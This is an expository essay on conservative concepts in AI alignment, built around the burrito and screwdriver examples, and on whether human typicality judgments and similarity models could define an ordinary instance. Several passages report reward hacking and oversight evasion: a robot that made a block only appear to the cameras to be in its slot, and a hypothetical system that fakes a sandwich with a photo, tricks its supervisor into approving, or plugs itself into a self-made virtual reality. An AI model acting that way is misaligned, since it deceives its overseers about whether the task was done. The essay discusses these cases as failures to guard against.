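# Human typicality judgments and non-metric similarity as targets for conservative concepts

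## Conservative concepts and the idea of an ordinary instance

A conservative concept is a simple rule, learned from a few approved examples, that admits as few other things as possible. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their users intend. The standard illustration is the burrito problem, in which a user shows an AI system five burritos and five things that are not burritos, then asks for a sixth burrito. The result should be an actual burrito that is safe to eat, not something that merely looks like one. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much early writing on alignment, sets out the problem and offers the conservative concept as one possible approach.

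A learning system normally looks for a simple rule that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Suppose the five non-burritos are a shoe, a brick, a lamp, a salad and a sandwich. The rule "a tortilla wrapped around a filling" separates them from the five burritos, but it also admits a burrito with botulinum toxin in the beans, because nothing in the examples gave the system a reason to add "and not poisonous". The user could add a poisoned burrito to the negative examples. But a system that has learned to avoid botulinum may still accept ricin, as Arbital points out, and a system that has learned about both may accept radioactive iodine-131. The user would have to foresee every way in which a burrito can go wrong. A conservative concept relies partly on the positive examples instead, which happen to contain no poison. If the system stays close to what those five burritos are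 like, it excludes dangers that nobody thought to mention.

Taken to its limit, the same caution defeats the purpose. The narrowest rule that fits the five examples accepts only their exact arrangements of molecules, so it excludes every poison but also any burrito beyond those five.

### Four rules for seven numbers

A number example illustrates the trade-off. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Arbital gives four rules that fit all seven examples.

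| Rule | What it admits | Simple? | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers | Yes | No |
| All odd numbers between 3 and 19 | Nine numbers | Yes | Yes |
| All prime numbers between 3 and 19 | Seven numbers | Slightly less so | More so |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four numbers | No | Yes |

"All odd numbers" corresponds to the tortilla rule. It includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are odd but have little else in common with 3 and 19. The bare list corresponds to the five molecular arrangements, and it grows longer with each new example. The remaining candidates are the odd numbers between 3 and 19 and the primes between 3 and 19. The definition of a conservative concept does not determine which of these is better, because it requires simplicity and smallness without specifying how to trade one off against the other.

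A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether this amounts to a classifier that avoids false positives, meaning things it wrongly admits. Another commenter wrote the suggestion as a formula that penalises false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and adds a term for complexity. If the system counts its errors on the ten labelled examples, the formula doesn't rule out a poisoned burrito. None of those examples is a poisoned burrito, so the tortilla rule produces no false positives to penalise. The general point, made in a reply in the same discussion, is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the system has to keep to things very similar to the positive examples.

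### Screwdrivers and sandwiches

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the research agenda that brought the problem to machine learning researchers, asks how a classifier could learn useful concepts that "exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases". Its example is a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make a screwdriver. The goal is a fairly average screwdriver, but an extremely tiny one might be cheaper and easier to produce, and could well fit a simple description of "screwdriver".

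They expect the tiny one because of a point made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If the learned rule does not mention size, the system can choose whatever size costs least. The narrowest rule fails because the system cannot copy any of its 10,000 examples to the precision of the scans, so it might report that it cannot make screwdrivers at all. Taylor and colleagues therefore want a concept that is neither maximally simple nor maximally small and that matches our intuitions about conservatism. They say they do not know whether such concepts form a natural kind (a real grouping rather than a loose family of cases that share a label).

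The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the four authors worked, later explained the idea to a general audience in the talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), with sandwiches as the example. A very small sandwich, a very large one and a toxic one all technically count as sandwiches, but they are unlikely to be useful to us in the way sandwiches normally are. According to the talk, a conservative system may reject some perfectly good sandwiches, provided that it does not accept toxic or bizarre ones.

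These descriptions rely mostly on the everyday words "average", "atypical" and "bizarre". The words suggest what might be called an ordinary instance, a thing that people would find unremarkable for its category. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists "Typicality (related to conservatism)" among its unsolved problems, but it only names the problem and does not explain what typicality is or how to measure it.

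### The burrito and its picture

Before asking what makes a burrito ordinary, one has to decide whether the AI system's rule should classify its sensor readings, such as images, or the objects in the world that cause them. Two burritos can look identical on camera when only one is poisonous, so no rule about images, however narrow, can tell them apart. Arbital concludes that the boundary has to enclose the objects themselves, or more precisely the system's model of them.

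Engineers have already met a mild version of this failure. A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems relays an account from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose group showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it would recognise as success. The robot placed the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. The commenter believes the group fixed this by giving the robot information about its joint positions, but extra sensors help only until a system finds a way to fool them too. Taylor and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system told to put a sandwich in a room places a printed photograph of one in front of the camera, puts a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the human supervisor into pressing the approval button.

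### Similar in what respects?

A machine can't usefully follow the instruction "stay close to the approved examples" until someone supplies a measure of similarity under which adding a trace of botulinum toxin to a burrito counts as a bigger change than replacing the beef with beans. By weight, shape, or the number of molecules that differ, a poisoned copy of one of the five approved burritos is closer to its original than any two of the approved burritos are to each other. Replacing the beef with beans is a far larger physical change, but nobody minds it.

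The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty, arguing that calling two things similar is uninformative unless we specify in what respects. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives the argument behind this. Any two things share arbitrarily many properties and differ in arbitrarily many, so counting matches can't establish how similar they are unless we restrict which properties count. For example, a shoe and a burrito both weigh less than a tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on without end.

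The techniques that Taylor and colleagues consider can be too strict or too loose about which new objects they accept. In generative adversarial modelling, one program makes objects while another tries to tell them from the real examples. If any difference counts, the second program can reject every new screwdriver, for instance because the first program lacks the exact shades of paint. Alternatively, a system could reduce each example to its important features and make new objects that match on those alone. This would accept new screwdrivers, but it may also accept strange objects that happen to match on the chosen features.

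Human judgment is a natural place to look for the missing measure, because a user who asks for a burrito means what people mean by the word, and "unremarkable" describes how people react. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) argues more broadly that AI systems and humans need to align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align values. A machine's measure of similarity can also differ greatly from ours. MIRI's talk describes an image that a classifier correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence, then labelled a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers changed it very slightly.

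Medin and colleagues report fairly good agreement between people who rate how similar things are, although perhaps less than one might expect. They also give a sceptical explanation, that experimenters and participants may share unspoken assumptions about which features matter, and that experiments tend to hold those assumptions fixed. The agreement is therefore encouraging for ratings made under similar conditions, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when conditions change. The judges also have to know what is in the burrito, since a person who sees only a photograph has no more information about it than the camera does. Psychologists can collect the relevant opinions directly by asking people how good an example of its category a thing is.

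### Distance as a stand-in for dissimilarity

A program can use such judgments only if someone turns them into a quantity it can compute. The traditional choice is the distance between points in a space, where each point represents an object and less similar objects lie further apart. Taylor and colleagues do this for the sandwich by mapping each state of the world to a short list of numbers and scoring it by how near it lies to a goal state in which a sandwich is certainly in the room.

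A metric, or mathematical distance function, assigns a number δ(a, b) to every pair of objects a and b, and obeys three axioms. One example is the straight-line distance between towns on a flat map.

- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. York is zero kilometres from York, and no other town is nearer to it than that.
- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a). Leeds is as far from York as York is from Leeds. (Walking times in the mountains break this axiom, since the climb takes longer than the descent.)
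- The triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). A trip from Leeds to Hull by way of York is never shorter than the direct line.

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) states the three axioms this way, then questions whether human similarity obeys any of them. *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared* (Decock and Douven) corrects this statement by adding that the standard definition also requires that only identical objects lie at distance zero. A function without that requirement is guaranteed only to be a pseudo-metric. For example, a distance computed from photographs is zero between a clean burrito and its poisoned twin, so it misses the one difference that matters, yet it can satisfy all three axioms as Tversky states them.

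Given a metric, a conservative concept could simply admit any new object within some fixed distance of an approved one. Which objects it admits then depends on the choice of metric. On the ordinary number line, 4 is one step from 3 and 14 is one step from 13, so a distance limit of one or more admits both 4 and 14, which the user ruled out. A smaller limit admits only the original four numbers. If we add 100 to the distance whenever one number is odd and the other even, the result is still a metric, but a limit of two now admits 1, 7, 11, 15, 17 and 21 along with the approved four, and none of the rejected numbers. The metric axioms do not favour either choice. Tversky remarks that they are very weak on their own, and that they are satisfied even by a function that puts every object at distance 1 from every other. Under that function, a distance limit would admit either only the five original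 burritos or every object in the world.

The axioms are weak, but they support useful inferences. Taylor and colleagues worry about a system that plugs itself into a virtual reality of its own making, in which a sandwich always seems to be present. Their representation might place this deluded state very close to the state with a real sandwich. But just before plugging itself in, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so that earlier state is plausibly far from the state with a real sandwich. By the triangle inequality, it must then also be far from the deluded state, so the representation makes a large jump in a single step. Forbidding such jumps might therefore keep the delusion away from the goal. This reasoning is sound for any metric, but if human similarity ratings replace the distance, it holds only if those ratings also obey the triangle inequality.

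Could a fixed metric reproduce the human sense of an ordinary instance? A fixed metric is a single distance function over all instances that does not change with context, task or purpose. If such a metric can do this, engineers could gather human judgments once, fit the function to them, and have a system use it to check each candidate burrito. Otherwise, the system would also need information about who is asking, what they want the burrito for and what they are comparing it with.

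## What typicality judgments measure

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. Most English speakers consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, although they know both are birds. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch turned this intuition into a rating task in the early 1970s, and most later studies have used some version of it. Her task is the obvious starting point for measuring how ordinary a burrito is.

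### Doggy dogs

For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) collected ratings from 209 students for 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, furniture and weapons. She left out food because it cuts across too many other classifications. The students rated each item from 1, a very good example of their "idea or image" of the category, to 7, a very poor example or not a member at all. In the instructions, Rosch explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which you would rather own. She also told students not to worry about why they felt as they did.

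The bottom of this scale combines two different answers. A student who thinks an olive is a poor example of a fruit and a student who thinks it isn't a fruit at all may both write 7.

The question also differs slightly from asking whether a thing is unremarkable. A Pekinese is a less typical dog, but seeing one in the park surprises nobody. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that a table is much more typical as furniture than a rug, although its author sees both every day. How often people encounter a thing has some effect on its typicality, but other influences matter more. A limit based on typicality ratings would therefore exclude some familiar, unremarkable things. That may be acceptable, since MIRI's talk allowed a conservative system to reject some perfectly good sandwiches. But a low rating alone doesn't show that an instance is odd.

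### What the ratings predict

Typicality ratings predict behaviour in tasks that don't mention typicality, so they reflect more than how people fill in forms. In an earlier study, Rosch found that the higher her typicality rating for an example, the faster people confirmed sentences such as "a robin is a bird". The effect extends to non-members, as the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983) notes, with people taking longer to reject "bat" as a bird than to reject "chair". When people list the members of a category from memory, they tend to name the typical ones first.

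People also draw stronger inferences from typical members. An essay on the website Read the Sequences recounts a study by the psychologist Lance Rips, who asked people about a disease among the birds on an island. They more readily expected it to spread from a typical species, such as robins, to a less typical one, such as ducks, than the other way round. People apparently treat what is true of robins as a guide to birds in general. The study measured people's expectations, so it does not establish that typical instances are the better guide. It does suggest that a user might want a typical burrito partly because people feel they know what to expect from it.

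### Family resemblance

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and not with members of neighbouring categories. On this account, that is why a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word refers to need not all have a feature in common. They may instead be like the members of a family, each of whom shares some features with some of the others.

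To test the first half of this proposal, they chose 20 items from each of six categories and asked 400 students to list attributes, with a minute and a half for each item. Twenty students worked on any given item. Two judges then deleted attributes that were plainly false, and gave an item credit for an attribute that students had listed only for other items if it was plainly true of this one too. If n(a) is the number of items in the category that have attribute a, the family resemblance score of an item i is

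F(i) = the sum of n(a) over all the attributes a that i has.

For example, if 15 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, having wheels adds 15 to a vehicle's score. Rosch and Mervis ranked the items in each category by this score and by the typicality ratings that Rosch had already collected, then compared the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the orders were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

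| Category | Rank correlation between family resemblance and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | .88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | .92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | .85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | .94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | .84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | .91 | 21 | 0 |

The correlations hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis replaced n(a) with its logarithm, so the correlations do not depend on the assumption that each additional item with an attribute counts equally. No category had more than one attribute that applied to all twenty items, but the five most typical items usually had many attributes in common. Rosch and Mervis think people insist that all furniture must have something in common, even when they can't say what it is, because they are thinking of typical items such as chairs, sofas and tables.

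A correlation among familiar words leaves open whether shared attributes cause typicality, because chairs differ from vases in many other ways. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories made of letter strings. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter occurs in all six strings, but M and Q occur in five, H and B in four, P and L in three, X and F in two, and J and S in one. A string's score is the sum of these counts for its letters, so PHMQB scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21, while JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The students saw the letters of each string in a scrambled order, so they could not see this pattern.

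Thirty students learned to sort strings into two categories, kept sorting them as fast as they could, and then ranked them by typicality. In categories built like this one, they averaged 2.8 errors while learning each of the two highest-scoring strings and 5.5 for each of the two lowest-scoring. After practice, they took 560 milliseconds to classify the highest-scoring strings and 692 to classify the lowest-scoring. They also judged the high-scoring strings more typical. In control categories, where every string had the same score, Rosch and Mervis found no significant differences on any of these measures. The students had never seen the strings before the experiment, so prior familiarity can't explain the effect.

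An experiment with another 20 students tested the second half of the proposal. Some of them learned the control strings alongside a category that used some of the same letters. They averaged 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped least with the other category and 12.6 on those that overlapped most, and they ranked the least overlapping strings as the most typical. The control strings had shown no significant differences in typicality before. The differences appeared only because the students now had to tell the strings apart from another category. This is an early difficulty for measuring typicality once and for all, since people's judgments depend partly on which alternatives they have in mind.

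### From kinds of furniture to individual chairs

Most of the evidence so far concerns kinds of things, such as chairs as a kind of furniture, but an AI system that makes a burrito produces an individual object. Rosch and Mervis also studied individual objects, using 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Thirty-two students rated the pictures for typicality, and 150 others listed the attributes of the objects shown. The correlation between family resemblance and typicality ranged from .69 for lamps to .94 for cars, so family resemblance predicts the typicality of individual objects too, though less consistently than for kinds.

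They deliberately used categories whose most commonly listed attributes are visible in pictures, so a hidden property had no way to affect the ratings.

The family resemblance formula can fail to lower a poisoned burrito's typicality score even when the system using it has detected the poison. Suppose that one of 20 burritos is an exact copy of a very typical one, except that it contains botulinum toxin. It keeps all the attributes it shares with the others and gains one that no other burrito has, "contains botulinum toxin", so its score rises by 1. In the logarithmic version, the new attribute adds ln 1, or zero, and the score stays the same. The poisoned burrito would lose points only if someone had listed "safe to eat" as an attribute, and people seldom list what they take for granted.

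However, people who knew about the toxin might well give the poisoned burrito a 7, the least typical rating. Rosch and Mervis found no significant relation between typicality and the number of attributes unique to an item, but their items were everyday things with ordinary peculiarities, and none was normal in every respect except a lethal one. A formula can predict human ratings of such items very well and still fail on the cases that a conservative concept most needs to exclude.

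### How far people agree

Rosch reported very high agreement among her students. When she split them randomly in half, the two groups' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher in every category. The averages for students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at .92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top item a 1.

Barsalou challenged this picture in a 1987 chapter by comparing individuals instead of averages. He correlated the ratings of every pair of people within a group and took the mean correlation. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reports that this mean ranged from .30 to .60 across Barsalou's 20 groups.

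Both results can be correct, because averaging cancels out individual differences. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

a standard result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Half of Rosch's sample is about 104 people. With n = 104, the averages of the two halves would correlate at .97 even if r were only about .24. Her figure is good evidence that the averages are stable, but it tells us very little about whether two particular students would agree.

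Scott's own data show the same gap. He asked 32 students to rate animals, monsters, fish and superheroes. On average, two students' ratings of monsters correlated at only .24, but the averages of two random halves of the group correlated at .81, close to the .83 that the formula gives. Scott nevertheless defends the averages, and he has a good argument that something in them is stable. He had a second group of 31 students rate items from ten categories, six of them Rosch's. The items appeared one at a time in random order on a computer screen, so that nobody could infer from a printed list what the experimenter meant by "toy". The correlations between this group's averages and Rosch's ranged from .81 for toys to .97 for weapons, although about 30 years and 3,000 miles separated the two groups.

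People don't agree perfectly with their own earlier ratings either. A blog post about Barsalou's chapter, *Barsalou* (2012), reports a correlation between a person's first and second ratings of about .92 after an hour, .87 after a day and .80 after a week or more. Most of the changes are to items of intermediate typicality. Scott suggests that people may just use the middle of the scale loosely, and notes that they rank items more consistently than they rate them.

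People seem to have somewhat personal versions of a category, which persist over time. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi (2015) had students in Sicily rate items in six categories twice, two weeks apart. They analysed 20 students, after excluding five whose answers were so alike that they suspected copying. Ratings by the same student correlated at .62 on average, and ratings by different students at .37. If people disagreed only because they were careless, the two correlations would be about equal. For vegetables they were .70 and .53, and for sciences .42 and .11. The correlations are probably lower than they would be for a full range of items, because Hampton and Passanisi deliberately chose items of moderate typicality.

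An AI system could use average typicality ratings in place of an individual user's, and the average is a better substitute than the correlations between pairs of people suggest. If every pair of people correlates at r, one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a very large group at about √r. For the Sicilian students that gives √.37, or about .61, almost the same as the .62 correlation with their own ratings from two weeks earlier. Barsalou's figures give a result between .55 and .77, somewhat below the .80 for a person's own ratings after a week or more. Both the average and ratings collected from the user in advance will miss some of what that user considers typical.

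The system can't safely recover a user's personal view by asking which features matter, either. Hampton and Passanisi also asked the students how important various features were to each category. They expected two people who agreed about which sports are typical to agree about what makes something a sport, but found no sign of this. How similarly two people answered one task predicted how similarly they answered the other no better when the category was the same (a correlation of .07) than when it was different (.09). Features predict typicality well for a group as a whole, but individual differences in one task do not carry over to the other.

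Typicality ratings of people may be even less stable. Garcia-Marques, Santos and Mackie (2006), in *Stereotypes*, measured how stable each person's stereotypes were over a few weeks, partly using typicality ratings, and found only low to moderate stability.

### Better even numbers

*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed that people give graded typicality ratings even for categories with exact definitions, such as odd numbers. A low rating therefore does not imply that a thing belongs to its category only to some degree. Educated adults report that 400 is a better even number than 798, though they know that both are divisible by two. Evenness has no degrees, so a typicality limit on even numbers might reject 798 for reasons unrelated to evenness.

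Membership in everyday categories is often unclear. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked them again a month later. A separate group of 24 students rated how typical the items were. The 30 students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that highly typical items belonged (a chair is furniture) and that unrelated items did not (a cucumber isn't). They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and many changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

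This is encouraging for a conservative concept of furniture, which only has to include clear examples such as chairs, on which people agree consistently over time. It can leave open whether bookends count.

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must be different things. A robin and a penguin are both full members of the category "bird", but the robin is more typical. Hampton (2007) replies in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that two measures can behave differently and still depend on the same quantity. In his threshold model, typicality and membership both depend on how similar an item is to the person's representation of the category. As similarity increases, typicality keeps rising, while membership stays near 0, climbs through a borderline region and then levels off at 1.

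Hampton illustrates this point with two functions, e^x, which rises without limit, and e^x / (1 + e^x), which levels off. As x goes from 4 to 6, the first grows from about 55 to about 403, while the second moves only from .98 to just under 1. Similarly, a penguin and a robin could differ greatly in typicality but hardly at all in membership. The model also helps explain why people waver over bookends. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh suggest that both the concept a person retrieves and the level of similarity they require may vary from one occasion to the next. A small variation can reverse a borderline judgment but not a clear one.

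Hampton tested the model against McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items in 17 categories. The proportion of people who accepted an item as a category member rose with its typicality, very nearly along the curve the model predicts. Most of the exceptions Hampton and Passanisi mention are animals. People rated bats as moderately typical of birds but very rarely accepted them as birds, and the results were similar for dolphins and whales as fish.

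These animals resemble one category but belong to another, because biology counts for more than appearance. In 1989, Rips separated similarity from category membership more sharply with an imaginary round object, midway in size between a US quarter (a 25-cent coin) and a pizza. People said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. In another scenario, a birdlike creature came to look like an insect after exposure to toxic chemicals. People considered it more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird.

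The bird case may depend on how people approach the question. *Concepts in Human Adults* reviews a study with a similar story and concludes that adults often rely on everyday ways of construing concepts even when they also have more theoretical ones. Explaining the pizza case requires only that people know some properties can vary and others can't, not that they have a theory about hidden natures. Hampton acknowledges that his threshold model does not address such separations.

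Bats are a fairly mild problem for a typicality limit, because people rate them as only moderately typical of birds and a strict limit would exclude them. But McCloskey and Glucksberg's items were names of familiar things, not things designed to resemble members of a category without belonging to it. The robot in Chelsea Finn's account found such a case, a block that only appeared to be in the slot. The close relation between typicality and membership for ordinary words is therefore weak evidence about what an optimising system might produce.

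### Pet fish

When people ask for a burrito, they usually specify a kind, such as a breakfast burrito or a burrito for a child. It can be difficult for a system to work out what is typical of a combined category like these from what is typical of its parts, a problem Osherson and Smith raised in 1981. For example, a guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish.

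One simple rule for combining degrees comes from fuzzy logic, a system that allows statements to be partly true. It sets the degree to which something is both a pet and a fish equal to the smaller of the two separate degrees:

pet fish(x) = min(pet(x), fish(x)).

People judge a guppy to be more typical as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish. A rule that caps the combined score at the lower of the two separate scores can't produce this result. If the guppy scores .5 as a pet and .6 as a fish, the rule allows it at most .5 as a pet fish. Averaging the two scores also fails, because the average can't exceed .6.

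The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee responded in 1995 by distinguishing typicality from membership. A guppy in a bowl is fully a pet and fully a fish, so its degree of membership in each category is 1, and the smaller of the two is also 1. The rule therefore works for membership in this case, but it doesn't explain the guppy's typicality.

Osherson and Smith had themselves observed that an object is often a better example of a modified category than of the original one, and Hampton's threshold model offers an explanation. A perfect red apple matches "red apple" even better than "apple" because the longer phrase also specifies its color. Its typicality can rise while its membership remains at 1 because the model limits only membership. Likewise, a guppy can resemble people's idea of a pet fish more closely than their idea of a pet or of a fish.

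That still requires someone to say what the combined idea contains. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore think this refutes the view that concepts are prototypes (summaries of a category that people compare new instances with), because they hold that the meaning of a phrase must follow from the meanings of its parts. Hampton thinks a prototype theory can meet the challenge, but he also notes that people's judgments about categories are sometimes consistently at odds with logic. For example, people do not treat "sports which are games" and "games which are sports" as the same category, and they include in both some activities that they would not call games. So even membership in a combined category does not always follow the rule that Kamp and Partee's reply keeps.

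People often use general knowledge to fill in what the component concepts leave out of a combined concept. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", which most people would presumably take to be a flashlight for catching trout, though in another context it could be one with a picture of a trout on it. Typicality ratings for trout and for flashlights don't contain that information. Similarly, a system could not learn from ratings for burritos and for breakfasts that scrambled eggs belong in a breakfast burrito and cornflakes don't. It would have to collect new ratings for the combined category or learn enough about breakfast to predict them.

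## Prototype and exemplar models

An AI system that relies on typicality has to predict the typicality rating of a burrito it is about to make, because nobody has rated that burrito yet. Psychologists have two main kinds of model for this. A prototype model compares the new instance with a summary of the category, such as the average of its members. An exemplar model compares it with individual remembered members. The two kinds of model rank instances the same way for many categories, but sometimes the most typical instance under one is among the least typical under the other.

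### How the models compute a score

Both models represent each instance as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size. The coordinates could be physical measurements, but the differences people perceive may not be proportional to the measured ones. A common remedy is multidimensional scaling, which Johannesson (1996) applied to pictures of mollusc shells in *Obtaining Psychologically Motivated Spaces with MDS*. People rate how similar the pictures in each pair are, and a program arranges points so that the distances between them fit the ratings, much as one could reconstruct a map from a table of distances between cities. Adding dimensions improves the fit, so researchers usually stop when another dimension helps only a little.

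A prototype model averages the coordinates of a category's members, and a new instance is more typical the closer it lies to that average. For a property such as colour, the most common value is a better summary than the average. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) points out that people who have seen red and blue things don't act as if they had seen purple ones.

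In Medin and Schaffer's context model, people judge a new instance by the similar things it reminds them of, not by a summary of the category. For each property on which two things differ, a number between 0 and 1 measures how similar they still are in that respect, and the overall similarity is the product of these numbers. If differences in colour and size each count as 0.3, two things that differ in both have a similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Identical things have a similarity of 1.

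One of their examples uses shapes that vary in colour, form, size and position, each with two possible values. If we write the values as 1 and 0, category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. Taking the most common value of each property gives the prototype 1111 for A and 0000 for B. A new shape, 0101, differs from each prototype in two properties, so a prototype model that weights the four properties equally favours neither category.

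The context model can. If each difference multiplies similarity by 0.3, the new shape has a similarity of 0.3 to 0001, 0.09 to 1111 and 0.027 to 1110, for a total of 0.417 for category A. It differs from each of B's three members in two places, so its total for B is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. The predicted probability that someone puts the shape in A is A's share of the combined total, 0.417 / (0.417 + 0.27), or about 61%. Most of A's total comes from the shape's close resemblance to 0001, an unusual member of A.

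Robert Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, uses a version that also handles continuous measurements, which psychologists call the generalized context model. When people can easily attend to the dimensions separately, the distance between instances i and j is a weighted sum of their differences:

d(i, j) = the sum of wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ| over all dimensions m,

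where xᵢₘ is the position of i on dimension m and wₘ is the attention weight of that dimension, which can change with context. The similarity of the two instances is

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j)),

where c determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Because exp(−(a + b)) equals exp(−a) × exp(−b), adding up distances in this formula amounts to multiplying similarities, as in the context model. Nosofsky suggests that the typicality of an instance is the sum of its similarities to all the stored members of the category.

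Multiplying similarities helps with the poisoned burrito because a single difference can outweigh any number of matches. Medin and Schaffer observe that a mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, yet nobody is tempted to judge it to be one. Suppose a poisoned burrito matches an approved one on nine properties, each counting as 1, and differs on a tenth, toxin content, which counts as 0.01. Their overall similarity is then 0.01. The family resemblance formula can't produce such a drop because it adds up shared attributes.

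A prototype model that multiplies similarities gets the same benefit, so the benefit does not depend on storing exemplars. In either model, someone also has to supply the 0.01, because five clean burritos provide no evidence that toxin content matters.

### Why similarity falls exponentially

The exponential in Nosofsky's formula comes from Shepard (1987), *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*. If someone has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability that they will extend it to another falls approximately exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Each additional unit of distance multiplies the probability by roughly the same factor, which is about 37% when c = 1.

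Shepard also gave a reason to expect this curve. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises it. Suppose someone eats an unfamiliar fruit and finds it good. She assumes that good fruits occupy some region of her psychological space that includes this one, but she does not know the region's location, size or shape. Her problem is to estimate how likely another fruit is to lie in the same region.

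The argument is easiest to follow with one dimension, such as the length of the fruit. If the region spans 4 centimetres, and every position that includes the first fruit is equally likely, then a fruit 1 centimetre longer falls inside it with a probability of 3/4. At 2 centimetres the probability is 1/2, and at 4 it is zero. In general, a region of size z also includes a fruit at distance d with probability 1 − d/z, provided that d is less than z. Since she doesn't know z, she has to average over the possible sizes:

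g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/z) p(z) dz, taken over all z greater than d,

where p(z) is how probable she considers each size after finding the first fruit. Small regions contribute only when d is small, so the average drops quickly at first and then levels off. If p(z) = λ² z exp(−λz), the result is exactly exp(−λd). This p(z) is what she gets if small regions are initially more likely than large ones, with probabilities that fall exponentially, and she then allows for the fact that a larger region was more likely to include the fruit she happened to eat. Other plausible choices of p(z) give curves of a similar shape.

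A system with one approved burrito is in much the same position as the person with the fruit, so Shepard's argument gives it a reason to treat nearby burritos as much safer than distant ones. But distance has to be measured in a way that is relevant to safety. Shepard proposed that evolution had shaped our psychological space so that things with similar consequences lie together, in regions that aren't consistently stretched in any direction. That may be true of ripe and unripe fruit, but it isn't true of food with a toxin that people can't see or taste.

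Marjieh and his co-authors (2024) tested Shepard's exponential law on natural images, rather than simple laboratory stimuli, and found strong evidence for it. But Nosofsky (1988) reports that his identification and categorisation data supported a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, which stays nearly flat at short distances before it falls. The choice of curve can change which instance a model scores as the most typical.

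### Four members on a line

Suppose a category has four members, at positions 1, 2, 8 and 9 on a line, and c = 1. Their average is 5, so the prototype score of a position x is exp(−|x − 5|). The exemplar score is the sum of x's similarities to the four members. At 5, the members lie at distances of 4, 3, 3 and 4, so the sum is

2 × exp(−3) + 2 × exp(−4) ≈ 0.14.

At 1.5, two members are only half a unit away and the sum is about 1.22.

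| Position | Prototype score | Exemplar score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.37 |
| 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, and those above position 5 mirror those below it. The prototype model gives its highest score to position 5, although the category has no members near it. In the exemplar model, position 5 has the lowest score of any position between the two pairs, and the highest scores are at 2 and 8.

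The difference could matter for a feature like temperature. Suppose the approved burritos include some straight from the refrigerator at about 4°C and some just off the grill at about 70°C. Their average is 37°C, close to the ideal temperature for many of the bacteria that cause food poisoning. A system that aimed for the average would make a burrito that was more dangerous than the approved ones and unlike any of them.

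The exemplar model can also make the empty middle the most typical position. When c is only 0.1, similarity fades so slowly with distance that every member contributes substantially to the score at every position. With the exponential curve, 5 still scores slightly lower than 2 (2.82 against 2.95). With the Gaussian exp(−(c · d)²) and the same c, 5 scores 3.53 and 2 scores 3.30, so the middle is the most typical position, as it is in the prototype model.

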